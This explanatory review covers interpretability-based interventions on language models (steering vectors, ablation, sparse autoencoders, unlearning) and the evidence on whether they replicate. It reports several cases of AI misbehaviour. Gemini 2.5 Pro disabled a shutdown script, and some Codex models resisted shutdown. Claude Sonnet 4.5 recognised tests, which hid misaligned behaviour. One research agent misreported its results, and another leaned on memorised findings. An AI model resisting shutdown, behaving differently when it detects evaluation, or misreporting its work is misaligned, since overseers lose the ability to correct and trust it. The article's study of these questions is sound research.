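# How often interpretability-based interventions hold up when independently replicated

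## What the interventions do and what counts as holding up

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour, and they often test a finding by changing the part and seeing whether the output changes as they expected. Such a change is an interpretability-based intervention. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where an intervention may target the tone of an answer, the refusal of harmful requests or the recall of dangerous knowledge.

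*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists controlling a model's behaviour and monitoring it for dangerous reasoning among the field's main goals. A developer who relies on an intervention for safety needs it to work on prompts and models that the original experiment did not include. If the effect occurs only in the original researchers' set-up, the developer has released a model with a safeguard that does nothing.

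### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a token's vector, based partly on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the small Meta model that Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers per token.

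Nobody can interpret those numbers one at a time, so much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a model encodes many concepts as directions in activation space, and that activations lie farther along a direction when its concept is more strongly present. Braun considers the idea well supported for some concepts but almost certainly false as a claim about all of them.

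Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 4,096, h = (2, 1), and a concept has the direction v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), where the hat marks a vector of length 1. The amount of the concept in the activation is the dot product h·v̂ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations without changing the model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a hundred mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, and the model replied to 42 of them with clarifying questions. A probe on the activations just before the reply began predicted whether the model would ask such questions with an accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. But the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of these replies, reached 0.72, so much of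 what the first probe picked up was the ambiguity of the requests themselves. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that a probe finds a correlation, and that only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information.

### Steering and ablation

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. The formula is h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. To find v, researchers usually write two sets of prompts, one that exhibits the behaviour and one that does not, average the activations for each set at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first.

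One of Braun's target behaviours is a preference for small rewards now over large ones later. A typical prompt offers 10 dollars today or 100 dollars after a week, as options (A) and (B). Braun ran each question through the model twice, once with the short-sighted letter filled in as the answer and once with the other letter, recorded the activation at layer 13 both times, and averaged the differences over 250 questions. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the most common methods of building a steering vector differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use, where in the model they read the activations and whether they apply a further linear transformation. Activation addition, a 2023 method, uses a single pair of prompts.

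Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts share and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector can capture length, syntax, overlapping words and answer format alongside the intended concept or instead of it.

In the two-number example, steering along v̂ at strength α = 3 gives (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). The amount of the concept rises from 2 to 5, and the part of the activation at right angles to v̂ does not change. Jalal-Kamali did the same in Llama with the direction that separated clarifying questions from direct answers, using seven strengths from −12 to +12. On 50 held-out requests, the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% at −12 to 40% with no steering and 86% at +12. A typical activation at that layer had a length of about 12, so the strongest steering added a vector about as long as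 the activation itself.

Ablation means removing or replacing one internal component to see what changes in the output. Ablating a direction v̂ subtracts the activation's component along it, giving h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂. In the example, h = (2, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v̂ is zero. Steering with a fixed α adds the same amount of the direction to every activation, whereas ablation doesn't change an activation that has no component along v̂.

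Jalal-Kamali ablated the clarifying-question direction at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can otherwise write it back in. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Because any disturbance can alter a model's output, a random control repeats the intervention with a random direction, feature or network to show what happens by chance. Here, ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23. The steering half of the experiment had a run at zero strength for comparison but no random control. However, steering with a random direction is unlikely to produce a rate that falls at strengths on one side of zero and rises on the other.

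Researchers also ablate larger structures, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a behaviour. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a graph and the circuit as a smaller graph within it. To find a circuit, researchers often swap activations between prompts. For example, while the model completes "the capital of France is", they overwrite one component's activation with the one it had for "the capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Components that move the answer are candidates for the circuit.

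Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, accept a successful ablation as evidence that the intervention changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. The result does not show whether other parts of the model would have served equally well, or whether the effect holds on unfamiliar prompts.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers must choose a concept before they can find its direction by contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds directions without labels. It learns to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature is one of these directions, together with how strongly it is active.

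Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the usual form. An encoder converts the activation into a long list of feature strengths, z = σ(hE + b), where E and b hold learned numbers and the function σ sets small values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = zD + c, where each row of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the number of active features multiplied by λ. Researchers hope that a rarely active feature will stand for something a person can name, but the training does not guarantee this. People or other language models name the features after training, by looking at the texts on which each feature is active and guessing what those texts have in common.

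To intervene, a researcher sets one feature's strength to a chosen value and decodes the list again. The difficulty is that the rebuilt activation is never exact. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4; when its reconstructions replaced the model's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore follow the procedure of the first large SAE study, from Anthropic in 2024, and add the reconstruction error h − ĥ back in after the edit. Everything except the edited feature then cancels out, which leaves

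h′ = h + (α − z)d,

where d is the feature's direction, z is now that one feature's strength before the edit, and α is the new value. So changing a feature is steering along a dictionary direction, with a push that depends on how active the feature already was.

If v̂ in the two-number example were a feature's direction and the encoder gave the feature a strength of 2, setting it to 5 would produce (3.8, 3.4) again, and setting it to 0 would produce (0.8, −0.6). But the encoder's strength need not equal the dot product, so switching off a feature can give a different result from ablating its direction. If the encoder had given a strength of 1.5, switching the feature off would produce (1.1, −0.2), which still has an amount of 0.5 along v̂.

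### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Such a model would keep all its other abilities. Retraining a large model for every request is impractical, so current methods try to approximate the result.

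Some unlearning methods change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, usually with an extra term that protects performance on other text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) retrains some layers so that activations on the unwanted material move towards a fixed random vector, while activations on other material stay close to the original. Other methods leave the weights alone and change only the activations. One SAE method finds features that are often active on unwanted text, such as text about biological weapons, but rarely active on other text, and sets them to a negative value whenever the model runs.

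A model that fails a virology quiz after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge but no longer produce it. The quiz score is the same in both cases. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal, since RMU changes them and Ren and colleagues still class it as a suppression method. To tell removal from suppression, researchers try to bring the knowledge back, for instance with further training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude from their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that the choice of recovery test affects the reported outcome. Two teams using different tests can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

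### Four tests of a result

A reproduction reruns the original code and data to check whether they give the reported numbers. In a replication, an independent team tests the same claim with its own implementation or its own data. A generalisation test applies the method to models, prompts or tasks that the original did not cover. In a comparison with a baseline, the intervention has to beat a simpler method, such as a prompt or a probe, to be worth using. Jalal-Kamali's swap of the two halves of the data is useful but is none of these, because one researcher ran one procedure on one model and one set of a hundred requests.

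Researchers define replication differently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on reproducibility and found that the word covered eight different concerns. About 16% of the papers dealt mainly with replication by a different team with different code or data, and 4% with whether the original code gives similar results on new data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) requires a replication to collect its own data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) also reserves "replicable" for work with new data, and calls a result "robust" if it holds when the code is rewritten and the data stay the same. A team that reimplements a steering method and runs it on the original prompts has therefore replicated it by Raff and colleagues' definition but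 not by the other two, so any count of replications depends on the definition used.

An invented example shows how much results on the four tests can differ. Suppose a team publishes a steering vector that makes a model admit doubt. The team tests it on 200 multiple-choice geography questions, each with one option that amounts to "I am not sure". With steering, the model picks that option 60% of the time, up from 20%. Another lab runs the team's code on the same model and also gets 60%, so the result passes the reproduction test.

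A different lab then writes its own code and questions for the same model and finds 20% before steering and 21% after, so the claim about doubt has failed replication. In the original questions the doubtful option was always (B), both in the prompts that produced the vector and in those that tested it, so the vector was pushing the model towards a letter. Rerunning the original code could not have exposed this flaw, because it was in the data. The published method also fails a generalisation test, as it has no effect when researchers try it on a second model with open-ended medical questions. Finally, the vector does worse than a baseline. Removing it and adding "say so if you are unsure" to the prompt gives 75% on the original geography questions.

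*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) recommends replicating a result before testing whether it generalises to new materials. Without the replication, the failure on medical questions would have been hard to interpret, because the effect might have been real but confined to geography, or it might not have existed at all.

An intervention can replicate and still work less well than a prompt. The published claim was that adding the vector raises the rate of admitted doubt from 20% to 60%. The lab that used its own questions contradicted that claim. The prompt's 75% is compatible with it, because both figures can be true of the same model. The 75% undercuts only the further claim that people who want a model to admit doubt should use the vector. Had the replication succeeded, the vector's effect would have been real even though the prompt worked better, and researchers might still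 have learned something from it about how the model represents doubt.

How much it matters when an intervention loses to prompting is debatable. Jørgensen and Hansen regard prompting as an important rival in practice, but note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Sharkey and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that if interpretability methods don't have to compete with the alternatives, researchers may favour methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best of cases. The stricter view is right for a developer choosing a safeguard, because prompting is available anyway and the model's training to follow instructions is a reason to use it. The fairness objection is stronger when the prompt might fail, as when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions, and the comparison should then include that user's attempts.

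## The main views on how far the results can be trusted

The argument about prompting is part of a wider disagreement over what to conclude when an intervention works in one experiment and fails in the next. Sceptics think many published effects are weak evidence until researchers have compared them with chance. Defenders of better practice blame the failures on poor choices of feature, strength or training. Those who favour using sparse autoencoders for discovery think critics have tested them on the wrong task, while pragmatists care only whether a method succeeds on a task that matters. Some people hold more than one of these views. Aaron Mueller, for example, co-wrote both the main paper for better practice and the critique by Joshi and colleagues, which disputes the pragmatists' view.

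### Chance and the analyst's choices

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They tested so many places without correcting for the number of tests that some passed by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

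Testing 200 useless measurements for correlation at the 5% level would give around ten false findings, which a standard correction removes. A probe's success on a random network is harder to dismiss, because even random weights turn different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. A probe on a trained model therefore has to beat the same probe on a random network, not just guessing. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to standard probing analyses, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. In other studies they cite, one of them led by Méloux, SAEs and circuit-finding methods also gave plausible results on random networks.

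Sceptics also worry that an analyst looking for a circuit has to make many choices, such as which prompts to use, how to ablate components and how to measure success. Lan and colleagues warn that switching from probabilities to the raw scores behind them can change how components rank in importance. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network carries out the same operation. Readers of either paper alone had no reason to doubt it until a third study showed that both were partly right and that their methods made them impossible to compare.

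Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applies a standard from auditing: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." He searched for one circuit in a small model under thousands of defensible settings. Of the two most common conclusions, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The circuits he found still agreed with each other more often than random circuits of the same size did, so he does not conclude that circuits are meaningless. He makes no claim about larger models.

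Some of these disagreements would remain even with more data. If a network has several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, ablating one may change nothing, because the others compensate. Several incompatible circuits may then fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability and consider it the field's deepest problem. They want researchers to report every explanation that fits, along with tests against random networks.

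Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply the sceptical case to repairing models. To fix a fault by changing a feature, an engineer needs the feature to affect only one behaviour, to have the same effect on similar inputs, and to be the only good candidate. Many features fail all three conditions. In one case they cite, a refusal feature found with chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text.

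The sceptics dispute how much a result without controls can support, but they don't claim that most findings are false. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues think that informality served the field well at first. Jalal-Kamali's ablation already meets part of the sceptics' demand, because it included a control in which ablating a random direction left the counts almost unchanged.

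### Failures of use

A feature is named after the texts on which it is active, so strengthening it does not necessarily make the model write about the same thing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defends SAEs by distinguishing input features, which track what the model is reading, from output features, which affect what it writes.

One input feature that Arad and colleagues studied was active on the word "primary". When they strengthened it a lot, the model began repeating "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Strengthening an output feature for hair by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. To tell the two kinds apart, they identified the words that a feature's direction most favours, strengthened the feature once on the neutral opening "In my experience,", and checked whether those words became more probable.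 Few features did well as both kinds. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features in late ones.

A researcher who picks features by what activates them will often pick ones that cannot steer the model. Arad and colleagues think this partly explains why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Dropping the features with weak effects on output improved the SAE scores two- to threefold, though prompting still scored much higher.

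Later work gives this view some support. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour worked poorly across several steering methods and tasks. An SAE can split one concept among several features, and features pointing in a similar direction to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so taking only the top scorers can miss useful features.

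Strength is a separate problem, because features differ in how hard a researcher must push them to get the same effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict the required push from the dictionary alone, by measuring how closely other directions crowd around a feature's own. Their measures scored between 0.61 and 0.82 at ranking features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one model, Qwen3-8B, they predicted whether a feature responded at all but not how the responsive features ranked. The measures were also less predictive in deep layers. They are useful for screening features but far from sufficient for choosing strengths.

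The better-practice view has an obvious weakness, because its defenders can blame any failure on the user. If researchers try enough selection rules, one will look good by luck, which is the same problem the sceptics raised. Méloux and colleagues add that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are themselves statistical remedies that people apply case by case.

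However, this view can be tested if the rule for choosing features is set in advance. Arad and colleagues' rule scores each feature before the real steering begins, without examples of the target concept. Another team could fix the cut-off on one model, apply it to a second, and see whether the chosen features steer better than the rejected ones. Joshi and colleagues also treat the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better rather than abandon them.

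### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks where the researcher names the concept at the start from tasks where the researcher has to find it. SAEs have mostly disappointed on the first kind, such as steering a model to be less flattering or removing its knowledge of biological weapons. Peng and colleagues argue that the successes come from the second kind, such as finding which concepts make people click on a headline. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be familiar, since a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

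SAEs do worse than probes and prompts on known concepts for ordinary reasons. An SAE's features cannot contain more information than the activations they come from, and a probe with enough labelled examples can use all of that information. Prompts benefit from the model's training to follow instructions. But SAEs are better suited to listing concepts that nobody has thought of, because someone must already have a concept in mind to label examples of it or ask for it in a prompt.

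Peng and colleagues offer two main examples. In the more prominent one, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of text, selected features that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other example, researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme.

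This use of SAEs can work even with unreliable features, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for that concept directly and stop using the feature. A bad suggestion wastes some of their time. But when the feature is used to steer the model, every error in it carries over into the output.

Some defenders go further and argue that even a flawless SAE could perform worse than a probe. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but spread it over many at the layer being tested. A probe can combine those many weak signals, but a method restricted to a handful of features can't. The argument is sound, but it doesn't make SAEs more useful for practical tasks with known targets.

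The case for discovery is convincing for headlines, because anyone can check the result against more headlines. It is weaker for claims about a model's internals. To confirm that the model had planned its rhyme, the researchers had to intervene on the features, which requires the same controls as any other intervention. Many safety interventions also start from a known danger. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that critics may consider known concepts more important, but reply that safety work also includes finding faults nobody anticipated. For example, one team used SAEs to search the human preference data behind model training and found that people often preferred toxic responses.

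### Success on proxy tasks

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind set out the pragmatic view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). After limited progress, the team gave up its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks more or less completely. It now judges research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals on future models that nobody can study yet. A proxy is good if success on it would make the researcher believe that the real goal had come closer.

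The team's experience with SAEs was a major reason for the change. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. After SAEs produced poor results on probing and unlearning, the team cut back its SAE research, although it still considers them a powerful tool for discovery.

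Pragmatists start with the simplest method that might work. In one case the team studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro was warned while solving mathematics problems that it would be shut down before the end, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its internals. The team now rejects its earlier belief that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

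In other cases a simple intervention on the model's internals is the best tool available. Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but pragmatists don't count that against the result.

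### The causal reply and what pragmatists can answer

Joshi and colleagues object that a method's success on a proxy is informative about other cases only if the evidence rules out rival explanations. They mean accounts of the model's internals under which the method would pass the proxy but still fail at the real goal.

Lee and colleagues give the example of training text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever one of them appears may track doctors or men, and no test on this text can show which. Suppose an engineer suppresses the neuron to stop a translation system from guessing a person's sex from their profession. If the neuron tracks men, the change could spoil translations of sentences that state the person's sex outright, and the engineer would not find out until the system was used on different text.

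Google DeepMind points out that the result on Sonnet 4.5 also has a rival explanation. The steering vector might contain something related to misconduct and so have caused the bad behaviour it appeared to uncover. The team doubts this, but the rise from 0% to 8% is consistent with both explanations. Applying the vector to prompts that the model already takes for real use could separate them. Misconduct should rise on these prompts if the vector promotes it, but behaviour should barely change if the vector only stops the model from recognising tests. Convincing prompts of this kind are hard to write, which is one of the team's reasons for using steering.

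Joshi and colleagues accept that unexplained methods can be useful for exploration. But they point to edits of a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and to steering vectors that fail on unfamiliar inputs. A developer with a safety-critical system needs to know when the method will stop working. The shutdown case supports their view, although it did not involve model internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instruction.

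The field's wording adds to the confusion. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might write "the circuit" after showing only that ablating some components changes the output. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of a young field and do not treat it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

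Pragmatists respond that they already tell researchers to look for ways their proxies could diverge from the real goal and to test on different data. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also acknowledges flaws in proxies it likes. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. The searchers' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

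They can also say that the causal standard sometimes cannot be met. Joshi and colleagues concede that evidence about what would have happened on a particular prompt is exceptionally difficult to get. Their scheme sets a lower standard for some methods than for others. For steering, it may be enough to isolate the group of directions that together carry a concept, whereas editing a single fact requires isolating the individual directions. No experiment today can rule out every way future models might differ. Developers use prompting and ordinary retraining even though both have the same problem.

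These answers narrow the dispute but don't end it. Attacking a proxy exposes only the rival explanations that somebody thinks to test, and a researcher who has just had a success has little incentive to think of more. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions so that others can see which one to check. Proxy success seems good enough for deciding which line of research to pursue. But the causal reply is right about claims that a safeguard will hold on untried prompts, because the safeguard could still fail on them despite good proxy results.

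The sceptics would ask for stronger evidence even for results on the proxy. Méloux and colleagues note that a benchmark without a random control or an error estimate can still produce spurious findings. Lan and colleagues point out that "steering well" has to be defined before anyone can say that a vector works, and they want researchers to check benchmarks against what happens after deployment.

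### Where the views part

Few of these researchers have made forecasts about replication. The expectations in the table follow from their arguments.

| Question | Sceptics | Better practice | Discovery | Pragmatists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do effects exceed random controls? | Often by less than published, sometimes not at all | Yes, with well-chosen features | Yes, for concepts that pass a separate check | It varies by task |
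| Does a second analyst reach the same conclusion? | Often not, unless both use the same settings | Yes, if both select and tune well | The features may differ, but a real concept should survive | On the success rate, yes; the mechanism matters less |
| Does an intervention carry over to new prompts and models? | Unreliably | Yes, after fresh selection and tuning | A new model needs a new search | Only where the proxy resembles the new setting |
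| Does SAE steering beat prompting? | Not against a strong prompt | Better features close much of the gap | Usually not, and it matters little | Usually not, so try the prompt first |
| Do SAE features beat probes on labelled concepts? | No | Better SAEs might | No | Rarely |
| Does unlearning survive attempts to recover the knowledge? | Less often than weak tests suggest | Yes, with better methods | SAEs will have no special advantage | Only realistic attacks can tell |

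Some of these questions do little to separate the views. Sceptics, pragmatists and advocates of discovery all expect SAE features to lose to probes on labelled concepts, for example. A better way to test the sceptics against the defenders of better practice would be for one team to publish a rule for selecting features and another to apply it, unchanged, to a new model. If the selected features steer well there, then poor selection caused some of the earlier failures.

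The pragmatists and their causal critics disagree about how often a method passes several varied proxies and then fails in deployment, which can be settled only by using the methods. If such failures are rare, attacking the proxies is probably enough. If they are common, and researchers could have predicted them by writing down the rival explanations first, the extra work that Joshi and colleagues ask for would be worthwhile.

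## How many replications exist and how they came out

Calculating a replication rate requires a list of published claims chosen by a known rule, an independent test of each, and a standard of success set in advance. Psychology, social science and cancer biology have had large projects of this kind. The main counts for interpretability measure things like how strongly researchers word their claims and whether their code runs. They don't give the share of interventions that hold up, but they do show where a second team is likely to have difficulty.

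### How strongly papers word their claims

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a three-level scale to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Their count is the one most easily mistaken for a failure rate. Evidence on the lowest level shows that two things are correlated, and evidence on the middle level shows that changing one thing changes another. The highest level covers what would have happened in a particular case, and whether a mechanism is the only one that could explain the behaviour.

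A probe that reads grammatical number from activations provides evidence at the lowest level, but Joshi and colleagues place the claim that the model "encodes" grammatical number at the highest. An experiment in which a steering vector changes the tone of a reply provides evidence at the middle level, so the claim that the vector "controls" tone is one level higher than the evidence supports.

Of the 185 claims Joshi and colleagues could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the evidence supported. Twelve of the 99 were counted only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just be a name for the circuit the researchers found. Treating those twelve as acceptable lowers the figure to 47.0%, so Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%.

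The uncertainty is wider than that range. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored the claims with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus again, then scored the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their rates ran from 34% to 66%, with Opus at 42%. Only 48% of the claims got the same judgment from all seven models on whether the wording was too strong.

As Joshi and colleagues warn, the 53.5% figure does not measure reliability. They score one paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm as too strong, yet several groups have independently replicated the paper's findings. A claim that stays within its evidence, such as "This vector raised the refusal rate on our prompts", can still fail to replicate.

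Joshi and colleagues searched citing papers, code repositories, forum posts and authors' retrospectives for replications of each claim. They recorded whether the claim had replicated, partly replicated or failed to replicate, or whether they had found no attempt. They report no rate from this coding, and the section of the analysis script that would tabulate it is inactive.

A replication rate based on this coding would also need to be interpreted carefully. Joshi and colleagues marked one 2024 evaluation of SAEs as replicated because its results were consistent with those of independent evaluations. That consistency is useful evidence, but it is a looser standard than requiring an independent team to test the same claim.

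### Whether the code runs

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 outputs of interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the papers. Ten were attempts by AI agents to repeat a known result, ten were investigations of open questions by AI agents, and ten were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. An AI agent did the auditing, working through a checklist three times for each output. Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, most often because of errors in running the code.

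The checklist is demanding because its reproducibility part has about ten items, and an output failed an item if it failed in any of the three runs. Suppose the auditor had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a flawless project on any one item in each run. About 40% of flawless projects would fail at least one item if the three runs always agreed, and about 79% would if the mistakes in each run were independent.

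Some checklist items also have little to do with whether a finding is true. One penalises code that repeats an earlier computation, and human experts using the same checklist agreed with the auditor on that item only 30% to 40% of the time. Many of the errors in the agents' projects came early, and the agent fixed them a few steps later.

A replication can fail even when the new result is better than the original. In a project on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the auditor got 0.72, which was outside the permitted 5% deviation. The agent's report was misleading because it didn't disclose that only the first 20 examples had been scored. The circuit did better on the full data, so the rerun did not weaken the case for it.

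The 90% figure covers 30 human and AI outputs together. More than 90% of 30 is at least 28, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories failed one or more reproducibility items. Over the whole checklist, the human-written repositories passed 78.9% of items on average, compared with 75.0% for the agents when repeating known results and 75.7% on open questions. Six of the ten human-written repositories reported error bars or another suitable measure of uncertainty for their main results, while none of the agents' projects did.

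One of the human-written repositories contains code for an unlearning method. The accompanying paper reported tests with probes and adversarial attacks, which help show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, but the repository had no code for either test. Another team could write its own tests but could not check the published numbers by rerunning the originals. In a different repository, on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story, one file would not open because it lacked a closing bracket. The audit counts both problems as failures, though the missing tests are much more serious for anyone deciding whether to trust the unlearning method.

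Neither case shows that the published finding is false. The ten repositories include work on editing and unlearning, but also a study of a chess-playing network and a catalogue of neurons, so they are not a sample of interventions. The audit is good evidence that a second team will often have to repair or rewrite code before it can start, but it doesn't show what the team would then find.

Passing the audit is weak evidence that a finding generalises. To pass the check on new models, a finding only had to hold for at least one example on one new model. Human experts thought some of these checks were too shallow. In one, the auditor tested only whether early layers had broadly the same function in the second model.

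### AI systems that repeat a claim from scratch

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, came closer to testing whether a new experiment would give the same result. They gave three AI systems only the claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics. The systems could not consult the paper or its code, so they had to design and run their own experiments. Three human experts and two language models graded the 48 attempts for their use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

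The human experts gave the team's own system, also called Mechanist, average grades between 83% and 92% on these four scales. The grades measure how well the system tested the claims rather than the share of claims that replicated, so an attempt that contradicted the original paper could still do well if it explained the difference plausibly. Wang and colleagues did not report how many claims held up. Even a count would have been imprecise with so few papers. If 8 of the 16 claims had held up, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 75%.

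Some replication attempts did not test the original method. One steering experiment called for Recursive Feature Machines, but Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used a more common way of building steering vectors instead. Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, while Mechanist tuned the strength on held-out data. If an attempt like this finds no effect, the original claim may be wrong, or the replicator may have tested a weaker method. Defenders of better practice would suspect the second explanation, and these changes give them a specific reason to do so.

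An AI system may also reach the published answer without needing the experiment. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component did. In the best-known task, a small model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent's explanations looked competitive with the human experts'.

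Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about that circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed the components by layer and position, with the published role of each. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the earlier analysis. Most of its explanations had avoided the original paper's terminology and its answers had contained mistakes, so a reader looking for signs of copying would probably have missed it.

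To see how much the agent relied on its memory of the paper, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the results and not simply reciting the paper. Accuracy changed little with less noise, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still detect the pattern in the data.

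Bai and colleagues found a more obvious case in the same task. Their research agent concluded that its experiment "strongly supports" the known circuit. But the circuit, run by itself, kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, so it slightly favored the wrong one. They suspect that the agent was remembering the published work. Someone who counted only the stated conclusions would have recorded this as a successful replication.

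Wang and colleagues reduced the risk that the AI system already knew the results by choosing recent papers and withholding them. But a model may still have seen a paper during training, and Mechanist can also search a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, where later work might describe the result. A replication by an AI system is more convincing when the claim is newer than the model's training data, or when the researchers have shown that the system cannot state the result beforehand.

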